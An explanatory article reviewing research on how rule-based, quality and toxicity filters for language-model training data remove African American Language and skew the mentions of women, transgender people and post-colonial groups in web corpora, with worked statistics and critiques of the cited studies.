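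Pages also had to score above 0.5 on fastText's English detector to enter the dataset, so the audit missed any dialect writing that scored lower. If those pages came disproportionately from one region or group, the audit understates that group's losses to language detection, and possibly to the other filters too.

The sample represents personal sites better than forums. A forum's about page describes whoever runs it, not the thousands of people who post there, and one random page stands for the whole site. Blogs hosted on large platforms may also lack their own about page. People who describe themselves in public may write differently from those who do not.

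Finally, each filter ran alone in the test, whereas in a real pipeline the classifier sees only the pages the rules have left. The rules would already have removed many of the product listings that lower the average, so blogs would make up a larger share of the remaining pages. A classifier set to remove the lowest tenth of those pages might then remove more blogs than it did in the test.

Running a dialect detector over the sampled pages would be a useful extension. According to the dataset's notes, researchers should minimise how much they infer about people beyond what those people have stated. Measuring a text's dialect, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, would fit this guidance better than guessing an author's race. The detector's errors on web pages would still be a serious problem.

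### Evidence since AboutMe

Later research confirmed that a classifier's effect on blogs depends on what it was trained to find. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens by format, using a small model trained on a large language model's labels. It then kept roughly the top-scoring 15 percent according to each of two newer classifiers. Personal blogs made up 22.9 percent of the full corpus, 16.2 percent of the text selected by FineWeb-Edu, which scores educational value, and 26.0 percent of the text selected by the DCLM classifier. Comment sections and discussion forums, which *AboutMe* could hardly measure, made up 8.3 percent of the full corpus, 4.4 percent of the FineWeb-Edu selection and 12.4 percent of the DCLM selection.

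These classifiers ran on text that had already passed a set of rules, so the results cannot show how those rules affected blogs and forums. But they reflect how a classifier is used in a pipeline more realistically than a test on unfiltered pages would.

Some developers have begun to question the Gopher thresholds, mostly because of their effect on technical text. *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates that the standard rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in its curated science, code and mathematics pages. Other developers still use the original limits. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline with the same 50-word minimum, requirement for two common words and limits on repeated phrases.

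*CuraWeb* reports the most detailed revision. Its developers found that a traditional rule set with the original thresholds would keep only 32.6 percent of their pages. They halved the minimum length to 25 words, dropped the ellipsis rule because it was imprecise, and exempted mathematics, science and code from all the rules. The revised rules kept 87.3 percent. Blogs and forums were not exempted, but the lower minimum should save many short posts, since the length rule removed the most pages in *AboutMe*.

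CuraWeb then uses a model to score each remaining page, including those posts, for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any page that falls short on one of the four. This step discarded 32 percent of the pages that the looser rules had let through.

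## Sixteen model-based filters on African American Language

*AboutMe* compared rule-based and model-based filters but did not measure dialect. Nicholas Deas and colleagues measured it in an experiment in *Data Caricatures*, though only for model-based filters. They ran 16 filters on web pages labelled as African American Language (AAL) and as White Mainstream English (WME). Thirteen gave the AAL-labelled pages a lower average score than the WME-labelled pages.

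### The pages and the filters

The pages came from RedPajama-v2, a collection of Common Crawl text with little filtering. The researchers took every page that the dialect detector scored at least 0.8 for AAL, then drew an equal number at random from the pages that scored at least 0.8 for White-aligned English. They list 235,490 pages for this test.

The filters cover most of the model-based designs that developers of open corpora have used.

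| Kind of filter | What it learned from | Used or tested for |
|---|---|---|
| Language detector | Text labelled by language | RefinedWeb |
| Toxicity classifiers | Comments labelled for abuse and obscenity | Dolma |
| Quality classifiers | Reference corpora made from Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit, or instructional text | The Pile, PaLM, RedPajama, DCLM |
| Perplexity filter | Wikipedia | DCLM |
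| Filters based on large language models | A large model's ratings, or a prompt that asks about quality | FineWeb-Edu, QuRating, DCLM |

Deas and colleagues used the developers' own filters where they could, but had to rebuild two, the classifiers for The Pile and for Google's PaLM model. They trained each copy on 250,000 examples of good text and 250,000 of ordinary text. For PaLM's classifier, they replaced an unavailable books collection with Project Gutenberg, which consists mostly of old books. They also drew 70 percent of its ordinary examples from the pages that CCNet ranks least like Wikipedia. The PaLM copy may therefore reject more informal writing than one trained on a random sample of the crawl.

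### What thirteen out of sixteen means

The researchers standardised each filter's scores and reversed the sign of the perplexities, so that a higher score always meant a page was more likely to be kept. The language detector and toxicity classifiers were among the filters that gave AAL lower scores, which agrees with earlier research on both kinds of filter.

If each filter were equally likely to favour either variety, 13 or more of 16 would favour WME only about 1 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the filters are independent, but they are not, because five were trained at least partly on Wikipedia and two are versions of the same method, AskLLM.

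The paper's chart marks only nine of the 16 differences as statistically significant at the 1 percent level, so at least four of the 13 lower averages were not significant. In a test this large, even a significant difference can be tiny. If the researchers ran a filter on every page, a gap of about one hundredth of a standard deviation would have been significant. The 13 filters therefore probably include some that clearly favour WME and some that barely distinguish it from African American Language.

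Page length may explain part of the gap. The AAL-labelled pages were on average two thirds as long as the WME ones, and some quality classifiers favour long texts, as the study of school newspapers found. An earlier version of *Data Caricatures* mentions choosing texts of similar length where possible, but evidently this was not possible here.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem. Native speakers found AAL features in only about 30 percent of the C4 pages that scored above 0.8, and the share may be even lower in RedPajama-v2. Only 1,042 of C4's 365 million pages scored that high, compared with more than 117,000 pages from RedPajama-v2. If these came from the 176-million-page sample in which the researchers counted AAL, high scores were over 200 times as common there as in C4. Much of the difference could be lists of artists and search terms that RedPajama-v2 still contains, since C4's rules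 remove many lists and fragments.

### Why two Wikipedia classifiers favoured AAL

*Data Caricatures* names two of the three filters that did not favour WME: RedPajama's classifier for Wikipedia-like text, and a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia from RefinedWeb, the web corpus made for Falcon. The result is odd because Wikipedia is written in standard English, so classifiers that favour similar text ought to penalise dialect. Deas and colleagues call the result interesting but do not explain it.

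The classifiers may have been responding to musicians' names, though this is conjecture. One page with an AAL score of 0.80 was a list of popular rappers, including Wiz Khalifa, Lil Wayne and Eminem. Another, which scored 0.75, was a track listing with guest artists and running times. Wikipedia has long articles about such performers and their records, so their names may be more common there than on the web overall. A classifier that mainly counts words would then give such pages higher scores, even though they contain no sentences. Lucy and colleagues found that their own Wikipedia classifier gave high scores to sites about music and film.

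An invented example shows how this could hide a bias against AAL. Suppose that 30 percent of the labelled pages are really AAL and score 0.5 standard deviations below the WME pages, while the other 70 percent are lists that score 0.3 above them. The average difference is

0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × 0.3 = +0.06

The filter would appear to prefer AAL slightly, even though it penalises every real AAL page.

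The perplexity filter was also trained on Wikipedia but evidently scored the AAL-labelled pages lower. This fits the conjecture, because a perplexity filter predicts each word from the words before it, and the next name on a list of rappers is hard to predict even if the names appear often in Wikipedia.

The WME pages could also be responsible. The detector learned White-aligned English from casual tweets, so web pages that score 0.8 or more for it may be unusually chatty. Wikipedia classifiers tend to give such writing low scores, as they did with personal blogs in *AboutMe*. If so, the two classifiers gave the WME pages unusually low scores rather than giving the AAL pages unusually high ones. Comparing their scores on only the pages that AAL speakers had confirmed as AAL with their scores on WME pages about the same subjects would help separate these explanations.

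### Interviews, lyrics and tweets

Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on AAL from three known sources, which avoids some of the problems with labelling web pages. These included interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which contains recorded and transcribed conversations, and tweets from the AAL-aligned part of the data used to build the dialect detector.

| Source | Texts | Average length |
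|---|---|---|
| Interview transcripts | 11,787 | 59.9 |
| Hip hop lyrics | 10,000 | 441.0 |
| Tweets | 50,000 | 19.7 |

Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than the other two sources. Twelve scored tweets higher than lyrics.

The researchers had expected the transcripts to do well because they contain few of the distinctive words found in lyrics and tweets. Transcribers also tend to use fairly standard spelling, while tweets may include spellings like "dat" or "finna". The result suggests that many of these filters react more to vocabulary and spelling than to AAL grammar, which occurs in all three sources. The evidence is weak because the sources also differ in subject, profanity and length.

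The test included no WME interviews, so it cannot show whether a filter treats an AAL speaker's interview as well as a WME speaker's. A filter could keep AAL interviews more often than rap lyrics and still remove most of the interviews.

Rule-based filters might rank the sources differently. If the average lengths are in words, a 50-word minimum would remove nearly every tweet and many of the interview excerpts but keep most of the songs. Rules against repetition would remove some songs because their choruses repeat. On the web, however, an interview would normally appear as one long page and pass the length rule.

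### Why the experiment cannot rank rules and models

The experiment includes no rule-based filter, so it cannot show whether rules would have treated the same pages better or worse. The comparison would be fairly easy to add, because RedPajama-v2 comes with precomputed values for common rules. Stranisci and colleagues ran word lists and classifiers on the same sentences, but they studied mentions of identity rather than dialect.

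The experiment also reports average scores, which do not directly give removal rates. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the AAL average is half a standard deviation lower.

| Cutoff | WME pages removed | AAL pages removed | Removal ratio | WME keep rate / AAL keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 22% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Strict | 90% | 96% | 1.07 | 2.7 |

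The same gap in scores produces a large removal ratio at the lenient cutoff and a large difference in keep rates at the strict one. Real scores may not follow a bell curve. For example, the copy of GPT-3's classifier in *AboutMe* gave most pages scores close to zero.

### How much AAL is left in finished corpora

The experiment does not measure removals, so the evidence for them has to be indirect. *Data Caricatures* also counts the pages in 12 open corpora that the detector labels as most likely AAL. The corpora below passed through very different filters.

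| Corpus | AAL-labelled pages | Main filters |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | Few |
| C4 | 0.07% | Rules, including the word list, and an English detector |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | Address list, rules and an English detector |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | Rules, an English detector and a quality classifier |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | FineWeb's filters, then a classifier for educational value |

FineWeb-Edu is the most useful case because its developers made it by running one more filter over FineWeb. The share of pages labeled AAL fell by a factor of about 33, from 0.03 percent (roughly one page in 3,300) to 0.0009 percent (one in 110,000). C4's word list lowered the AAL share by only about a third.

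A model-based filter appears to have reduced the AAL share far more than the most criticised rule did, but the two figures are hard to compare for several reasons.

### Sampling error and rounding

Deas and colleagues counted every page in FineWeb-Edu but only a 250-gigabyte sample of FineWeb. Sampling error matters little here, because their 99 percent confidence interval for FineWeb, 0.025 to 0.035 percent, puts the fall between 28-fold and 39-fold. Using their page counts instead of the rounded percentages gives a 31-fold fall.

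RedPajama-v2's share is much less certain. The paper reports 0.18 percent, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.27, but its page counts of 684,099 AAL-labelled pages among 176 million give 0.39 percent. The published share may be an average over files of different sizes, though the paper does not say so.

### Detector errors

If the detector is right more often in one corpus than in the other, the true fall is

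true fall = 33 × precision in FineWeb / precision in FineWeb-Edu

Nobody has published the detector's precision for either corpus. If it were 40 percent in FineWeb and 80 percent in FineWeb-Edu, the true AAL share would have fallen about 17-fold. If it were 40 percent in FineWeb but only 20 percent in FineWeb-Edu, the share would have fallen 67-fold. Even if every AAL label in FineWeb-Edu were correct, precision in FineWeb would have to be below 5 percent for the classifier to have reduced the AAL share no more than C4's word list did. Precision that low seems unlikely, though the formula ignores AAL pages that the detector misses.

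The published examples suggest that the labelled pages in the two corpora differ in kind. A FineWeb page promotes a rapper's new track and invites readers to download it. A FineWeb-Edu page quotes a speaker describing how to boil roots with whisky to make a family tonic, in spelling that imitates the speaker's pronunciation. A classifier for educational value would understandably keep the account of folk medicine and reject the advertisement. Part of the fall may therefore come from removing music promotion rather than AAL.

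Detector errors are a bigger problem for comparisons with corpora that contain computer code. The detector gave an AAL score of 0.80 to a block of hash symbols and equals signs in Olmo-mix, and 0.57 to a passage of machine-readable markup in The Pile.

### Different starting text

C4's two copies differ only in the word list. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are almost as closely matched, though the sampled version of FineWeb may not cover exactly the same crawls.

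The other corpora differ in crawl dates, text extraction, duplicate removal and several filters at once. FineWeb's AAL share is one sixth of RedPajama-v2's, even though FineWeb's developers used no quality classifier. Emami Gohari and colleagues list its filters as an address list, an English detector, Gopher's rules and most of C4's, plus near-duplicate removal. The rules might remove a great deal of AAL, or they might equally remove the lists of artists and search terms that the AAL detector mistakes for AAL.

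Such comparisons can prove little. RefinedWeb's developers used rules similar to FineWeb's and also avoided quality classifiers, yet 0.12 percent of RefinedWeb's pages have the AAL label, four times FineWeb's share.

Without a count of AAL pages at each stage, we also can't tell which filter lowered DCLM-Baseline's share. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the English filter alone leaves 28.2 percent of the tokens in DCLM-Baseline's source text, and the full set of RefinedWeb-style filters leaves 13 percent. The quality classifier is applied only to what remains after those filters and the removal of duplicates.

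### The classifier removed far more of everything

C4's word list removed about 8 percent of pages, whereas FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 8.7 percent. If the same percentage applies to pages, the classifier kept about 8.7 / 33 = 0.26 percent of pages labelled AAL.

| Measure | C4's word list | FineWeb-Edu's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All pages removed | 8% | 91% |
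| AAL-labelled pages removed | 37% | 99.7% |
| Removal ratio | 4.9 | 1.09 |
| Fall in AAL share | 1.5-fold | 33-fold |

The classifier removed a larger percentage of AAL-labelled pages than the word list did and lowered their share much more. The word list had a far higher removal ratio, but a filter as strict as the classifier cannot have a ratio above 1.1.

A rough calculation can compare the two if we assume that the word list also ranks pages on a scale, with the same bell-shaped spread for AAL-labelled pages as for all pages. Removing 37 percent of AAL-labelled pages and 8 percent of all pages would then require a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations between the two averages. If a filter with that gap removed 91 percent of all pages, the AAL share would fall about 13-fold. The actual 33-fold fall corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations.

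Under these assumptions, much of the difference between the word list and the classifier comes from how strict each one is. Even allowing for this, the classifier appears to remove a somewhat larger share of AAL-labelled pages, but the margin is too small to trust because the labels are uncertain and the curve is invented.

FineWeb's developers also released a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, with a cutoff of 2 instead of 3, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36 percent of FineWeb. A better test would be to count AAL-labelled pages in both versions, which would show how quickly their share falls as the same classifier becomes stricter.

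The classifier selects educational text, and many AAL-labelled web pages are about entertainment. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used it to score 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and found that it clearly favoured some subjects, such as science. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the average score in all 26. The fall in AAL could come from subject, style or both, and we cannot tell which from the corpus counts. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline rather than a typical corpus, because it deliberately favours educational pages over everyday language.

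### Is there enough AAL to filter?

Deas and colleagues suggest that the supply of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a corpus more than filters do. Most of the filters they tested favored interview transcripts over lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online, so even a filter that favors natural AAL speech has little of it to keep.

The corpus counts partly support this argument. *Data Caricatures* cites an estimate that 80 percent of African Americans, or about 10 percent of all Americans, speak AAL. Even in lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, only 0.18 percent of pages are labeled AAL, about one fifty-fifth of that 10 percent, so removing every later filter would not close the gap.

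However, the population is a poor guide to how much AAL we should expect. Much of the English-language web comes from companies or from people outside the United States, and many AAL speakers write in standard English when they publish online. RedPajama-v2 has also had some filtering, and the detector may miss AAL that doesn't use the vocabulary of tweets.

Filters still matter when sources are scarce. Filtering FineWeb into FineWeb-Edu lowered the AAL share about 33-fold, similar in scale to the gap between the population and RedPajama-v2. For C4, supply probably matters more than the word list did, since AAL-labelled pages were already scarce before the list was applied. For a corpus like FineWeb-Edu, the classifier may matter as much as supply.

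Developers can also restrict the supply of AAL when they choose their sources. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and only 858 of its 8 million pages (0.01 percent, the same share as in DCLM-Baseline) have the AAL label. Combining open corpora also adds less AAL than their separate counts suggest, because 17 percent of the AAL-labelled pages that Deas and colleagues found appeared in more than one corpus.

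### When more AAL text is not better

Adding rap lyrics, old tweets and advertisements in imitation AAL could raise the share of AAL in training text, but Deas and colleagues warn that this could harm AAL speakers. Collecting personal writing without the writers' consent can put their privacy at risk, and exaggerated or mocking text can teach a model a caricature of the language.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared three models with native speakers of AAL and found that the models underused some of its features and misused others. This suggests that a model's AAL needs checking against how people really speak, but it doesn't show that poor training data is the cause.

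Deas and colleagues recommend that developers involve AAL speakers in choosing sources, especially for models meant for medicine or law, where these speakers already face worse treatment. They also recommend adding AAL to the benchmarks that developers use to choose filters. Developers who removed AAL might then see lower scores.

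## Word lists and toxicity classifiers on the same sentences

*Data Caricatures* tested 16 filters, including toxicity classifiers but no word lists. Two studies led by Marco Stranisci ran both types of filter on the same web text, but they counted mentions of people and identities rather than dialect. Evidence on how toxicity classifiers treat African American Language (AAL) therefore has to come mainly from research on the labels used to train them.

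### What a toxicity classifier learns

Developers train a toxicity classifier by adjusting it until its scores match annotators' labels as closely as possible. A common measure of the mismatch for one comment is

loss = −[y × log(s) + (1 − y) × log(1 − s)]

where s is the model's score between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if annotators marked the comment as toxic and 0 if they did not. Suppose that 100 comments look alike to the model and annotators marked 40 of them as toxic. The total loss is lowest when s is 0.4. The score therefore estimates how often annotators would object to such a comment, and a comment they misread counts as much as one they understood.

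A toxicity classifier can give a group's words high toxicity scores even if annotators read every comment correctly. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), researchers showed in 2018 that identity terms become false signals of toxicity when they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples.

### How annotators read AAL

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In the first, of 24,783 tweets, scores from Blodgett and colleagues' AAL detector correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the second, of 99,996 tweets, the scores correlated with the label "abusive" at 0.35.

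The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier labeled 46.3 percent of inoffensive AAL tweets offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of inoffensive White-aligned tweets. The second wrongly labeled 26.0 percent of AAL tweets abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of White-aligned ones. These error rates are based on the annotators' labels, so if annotators marked some harmless AAL tweets as offensive, the true error rates for AAL are higher.

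Profanity complicates these results. The first collection contains tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAL tweets probably contain more slurs and swearing than AAL tweets in general. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was African American. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across language varieties.

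Their best evidence about annotators comes from an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Crowd workers who saw only the tweet said that an AAL tweet could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. The figure was 33.1 percent for workers who were also shown which dialect the tweet was probably in, and 30.1 percent for those prompted to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were identical, so the difference must come from how people read them, though some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

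Annotators can miss that "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday" in AAL. Jigsaw's Perspective classifier gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all tended to label AAL abusive at substantially higher rates. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL posts as toxic, but annotators' race made no difference to these ratings. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

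Recent filters err in different directions on dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) used prompts translated into several dialects to test filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless prompts in standard English, 32 percent in AAL and 44 percent in Chicano English, but only 8 percent in Jamaican English. Another detected less of the toxic content when it was in dialect. These filters do not select training text, but the results suggest that developers need to test each classifier on each dialect.

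Training methods can also reduce the bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of AAL. This substantially reduced false alarms on AAL and barely affected hate speech detection.

### Dolma's cutoff and its dialect check

*Dolma* trained two fastText toxicity classifiers, one for hate and one for obscene content, on comments that Jigsaw had collected. The classifiers score each sentence separately, and the pipeline deletes any sentence that scores above the cutoff but keeps the rest of the page.

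Deleting sentences that scored above 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text, while a cutoff of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed the extra text. They planned to filter more strictly in later versions.

The choice of cutoff could matter a great deal for dialect. If annotators misread as toxic 5 percent of harmless sentences containing a certain AAL construction, a classifier that had learned their labeling patterns perfectly would give each such sentence a score of 0.05. The looser cutoff would keep all of these sentences, and the stricter one would delete them all.

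Dolma's developers also tested their toxicity classifier on different varieties of English, which *What Are They Filtering Out?* calls a notable exception to developers' general neglect of this problem. The test compared English from different countries, so it does not show how the classifier treats AAL.

### Seven filters on sentences that name people

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier compared two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used Wikidata to find the gender and origin of people named in the pages.

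Each sample held about 128,000 mentions of people, and 79 percent of those mentions were of men. The study divides people into "Western" and "post-colonial", and the second group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Women's rate / men's | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Women's rate / men's |
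|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.8 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 1.9 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.3 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5 |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 1.2 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 1.0 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 4.2 | 0.22% | 0.52% | 2.4 |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 0.8 | 17.2% | 11.2% | 0.7 |
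| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 0.7 | 42.6% | 33.4% | 0.8 |

C4's list removed more mentions of every group than any toxicity classifier did. But the fastText classifier and profanity-check, which The Pile's developers used, removed mentions of men and women less evenly than the list did. Because of rounding, the fastText ratio for Western people could be from 2.4 to 3.8, but even 2.4 is higher than the list's ratio.

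Because the classifiers removed so little, part of this difference could come from their cutoffs. With a rough correction based on the previous part's bell-curve assumption, the estimated gap between Western women's and men's average scores is 0.27 standard deviations for C4's list, 0.38 for the fastText classifier and 0.49 for profanity-check. The two classifiers still look more uneven than the list, if the assumption is roughly right.

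None of the harm filters changed women's share of mentions much. It was 21.5 percent before filtering, 21.2 percent after C4's list and 21.4 percent after either of the two uneven classifiers. The quality classifier trained on OpenWebText raised the share to 24.7 percent, even though it removed a third of all mentions of women, about eight times as many as C4's list did.

C4's list removed people of post-colonial origin less often than Western people of the same gender, and the Hatebase list removed them more often. The Wikipedia-trained quality classifier removed more post-colonial men than Western men but fewer post-colonial women than Western women.

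### What the lists and classifiers caught

Pornography explains part of the gap between men and women. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which was not one of the five most common occupations for these women in the samples. Among men, the most frequently removed occupations were mostly the most common ones. Developers probably intended some of the extra removals of women, but the study does not report how many.

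The words that triggered the lists also suggest some mistakes. The most frequent match from C4's list was "dick", and since every sentence in the test named a person, some may have been about men called Dick. If so, the error raised the removal rate for men and made the list's effects look more balanced than they are. The Hatebase list consists mainly of slurs, but its five most frequent matches included "married to", which appears in many harmless biographies.

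The classifiers flagged different sentences as harmful. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. The cutoffs explain part of the difference, because the researchers required a score of 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check but used the fastText classifier's own label.

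Developers who run several filters lose more text than any single filter's removal rate suggests. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for toxic language in C4 after a word list had already removed pages from it. Another word list found toxic language in only 0.01 percent of the corpus, but a classifier found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75 percent of the documents. *Dolma* reports that its quality, toxicity and duplicate filters overlapped very little.

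The quality classifiers were poor at removing harmful text. The one trained on OpenWebText removed 45 percent of all sentences but only 31 percent of those that a harm filter had flagged. The one trained on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences and about 10 percent of the flagged ones. Filtering with either classifier would raise the proportion of flagged sentences in the remaining text.

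The table probably understates how much more text C4's list removes in practice. The test counted sentences, but C4 discards a whole page for one listed word, while Dolma deletes only the sentence its classifier flags. If one sentence on a 40-sentence page about women's health triggers both filters, C4 loses all 40 sentences and Dolma loses one.

### Four filters on mentions of gender and origin

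In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit of C4's list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier based on a language model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They searched 102,727 pages from the same Common Crawl snapshot for named people and for words that refer to gender identities and nationalities. The table gives the share of sentences that three of the filters flagged. HateBERT flagged fewer than 1 percent in every group.

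| Sentences that mention | C4's word list | Hatebase word list | Dolma's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% |

The researchers calculated these rates on a "flagged set" of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. This is why the rates are so much higher than in the earlier study, where C4's list removed at most 4.2 percent of any group's mentions. They do not show how often each filter would flag a group's sentences in ordinary web text.

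Comparing groups on such a set can be misleading, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the list only | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged by the classifier only | 10 | 40 |
| List's true removal rate | 4% | 4% |
| List's rate within the flagged set | 80% | 50% |

The list treats the two groups identically, but its rate within the flagged set is 1.6 times as high for group A. The audit's figures for C4's list have the same ratio (76.8 / 48.5 = 1.6), so they do not show that the list removes transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, though it may well do so.

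The audit can still be used to compare the filters with each other. A filter's true removal rate for a group is its rate within the flagged set multiplied by the share of the group's sentences that are in the set. That share is unknown, but it is the same for both filters, so it cancels out:

list's removal ratio / classifier's removal ratio = (76.8 / 48.5) / (20.5 / 23.0) = 1.8

C4's word list removes about 3.7 times as many transgender mentions as Dolma's classifier does. It also removes them more disproportionately relative to cisgender mentions.

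The same calculation for women and men gives 1.2, so the list is slightly more uneven than the classifier. This contradicts the earlier study, where the result would have been 0.6 because the fastText classifier was more uneven. The audit covered words for gender as well as names. It also probably used a less strict version of the comparison, since C4's list flagged only twice as many mentions of men as Dolma's classifier did, compared with about eight times as many in the earlier study. Which filter is fairer to women evidently depends on such details.

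The published numbers are also inconsistent. If every sentence in the set was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group must add up to at least 100 percent, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3 percent. The audit also lists 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences, which add up to 329,869, but gives the combined total as 308,308, possibly because some sentences are in both sets. The comparison between filters still holds if the flagged set includes every sentence that either filter flagged.

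The result for Central America needs particular caution because a rate of 99.3 percent is so extreme that many of the sentences may come from one kind of page, such as near-identical advertisements on adult sites. The audit does not report whether they do. Its confidence intervals for these rates are calculated as if every sentence were independent, so they would be too narrow if a few sites supplied most of the examples.

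Both studies count mentions of a group regardless of who wrote them, so they are evidence about the representation of minority groups but not about the removal of community writing.

### What two annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter flagged. This figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the sample was chosen partly for disagreements between systems and so is likely to contain less blatant pornography, which several systems would flag.

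The figure also depends on how the researchers combined the students' answers. If the students were about equally strict, their 85 percent agreement and kappa of 0.46 imply that each wanted to remove roughly 17 percent of the 500 sentences. Removing every sentence that at least one student objected to would then cut about 24 percent of the sample, while removing only those that both objected to would cut about 9 percent.

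Even the stricter policy would keep most of the sample, so it seems safe to conclude that these filters flag a lot of acceptable text. The students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it held practical information, a reason they gave for 76 sentences. One of these describes how to examine the inside of a wart, and only Dolma's classifier flagged it. The students wanted to keep 37 sentences because they represented a group and 16 because they were first-person testimony, which is the closest the audit comes to community writing.

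The students also found harmful sentences that all four filters missed, including racially objectifying advertisements for sexual services. Making the filters stricter would catch more of these advertisements but also remove more of the sentences that the students valued.

### The effects of harm filtering on models

Developers have good reason to filter harmful text, because models learn to produce slurs and threats if their training text contains them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* warns that unfiltered data can also spread misinformation and amplify social biases. The study separates harmful pages by intent into "topical" and "toxic". A list of single words cannot make this distinction, but a filter that made it reliably could keep a discussion of racist abuse while removing the abuse itself.

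Much of the concern about the side effects of reducing toxicity goes back to Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and measured the resulting models' perplexity on harmless tweets, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White Mainstream English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before treatment, perplexity on African American Language was about three times that on White Mainstream English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high as on White Mainstream English.

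Crowd workers also compared the treated models' continuations of tweets with those of the original GPT-2. Quality fell for both varieties, but more for AAL, and the treated models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute this to annotators marking AAL and identity terms as toxic too often, which caused methods trained on those labels to suppress both.

The results from Xu and colleagues are weaker evidence about training filters than some later citations suggest, because the researchers changed a model that had already learned from unfiltered text. Of their four methods, the one most like a training filter was to train GPT-2 further on comments labelled as non-toxic.

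The AAL tweets came from the paired collection by Groenwold and colleagues. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that the AAL version contained more swear words than the standard one in over 10 percent of pairs. The standard versions are also more formal, partly because workers were instructed to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Xu and colleagues excluded toxic tweets, which probably removed much of the swearing, but differences in formality may still explain part of the gap between the varieties.

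*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of removing toxic text before training. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, by Stranisci and colleagues, summarises the result as less unsafe output but lower benchmark scores. It adds that filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text, probably because they had seen fewer examples of it.

Later results are more favourable to filtering. Dolma's stricter cutoff improved benchmark scores, although its developers used a different classifier and different tests from Longpre and colleagues. Anthropic removed documents that a model had scored as harmful and reported no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code and prose. That experiment targeted dangerous knowledge, as did EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which removed text that could help someone make biological weapons. A filter for weapons research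 should be much less likely to react to dialect than one for offensive language, so these two experiments provide little evidence about how toxicity filtering affects AAL.

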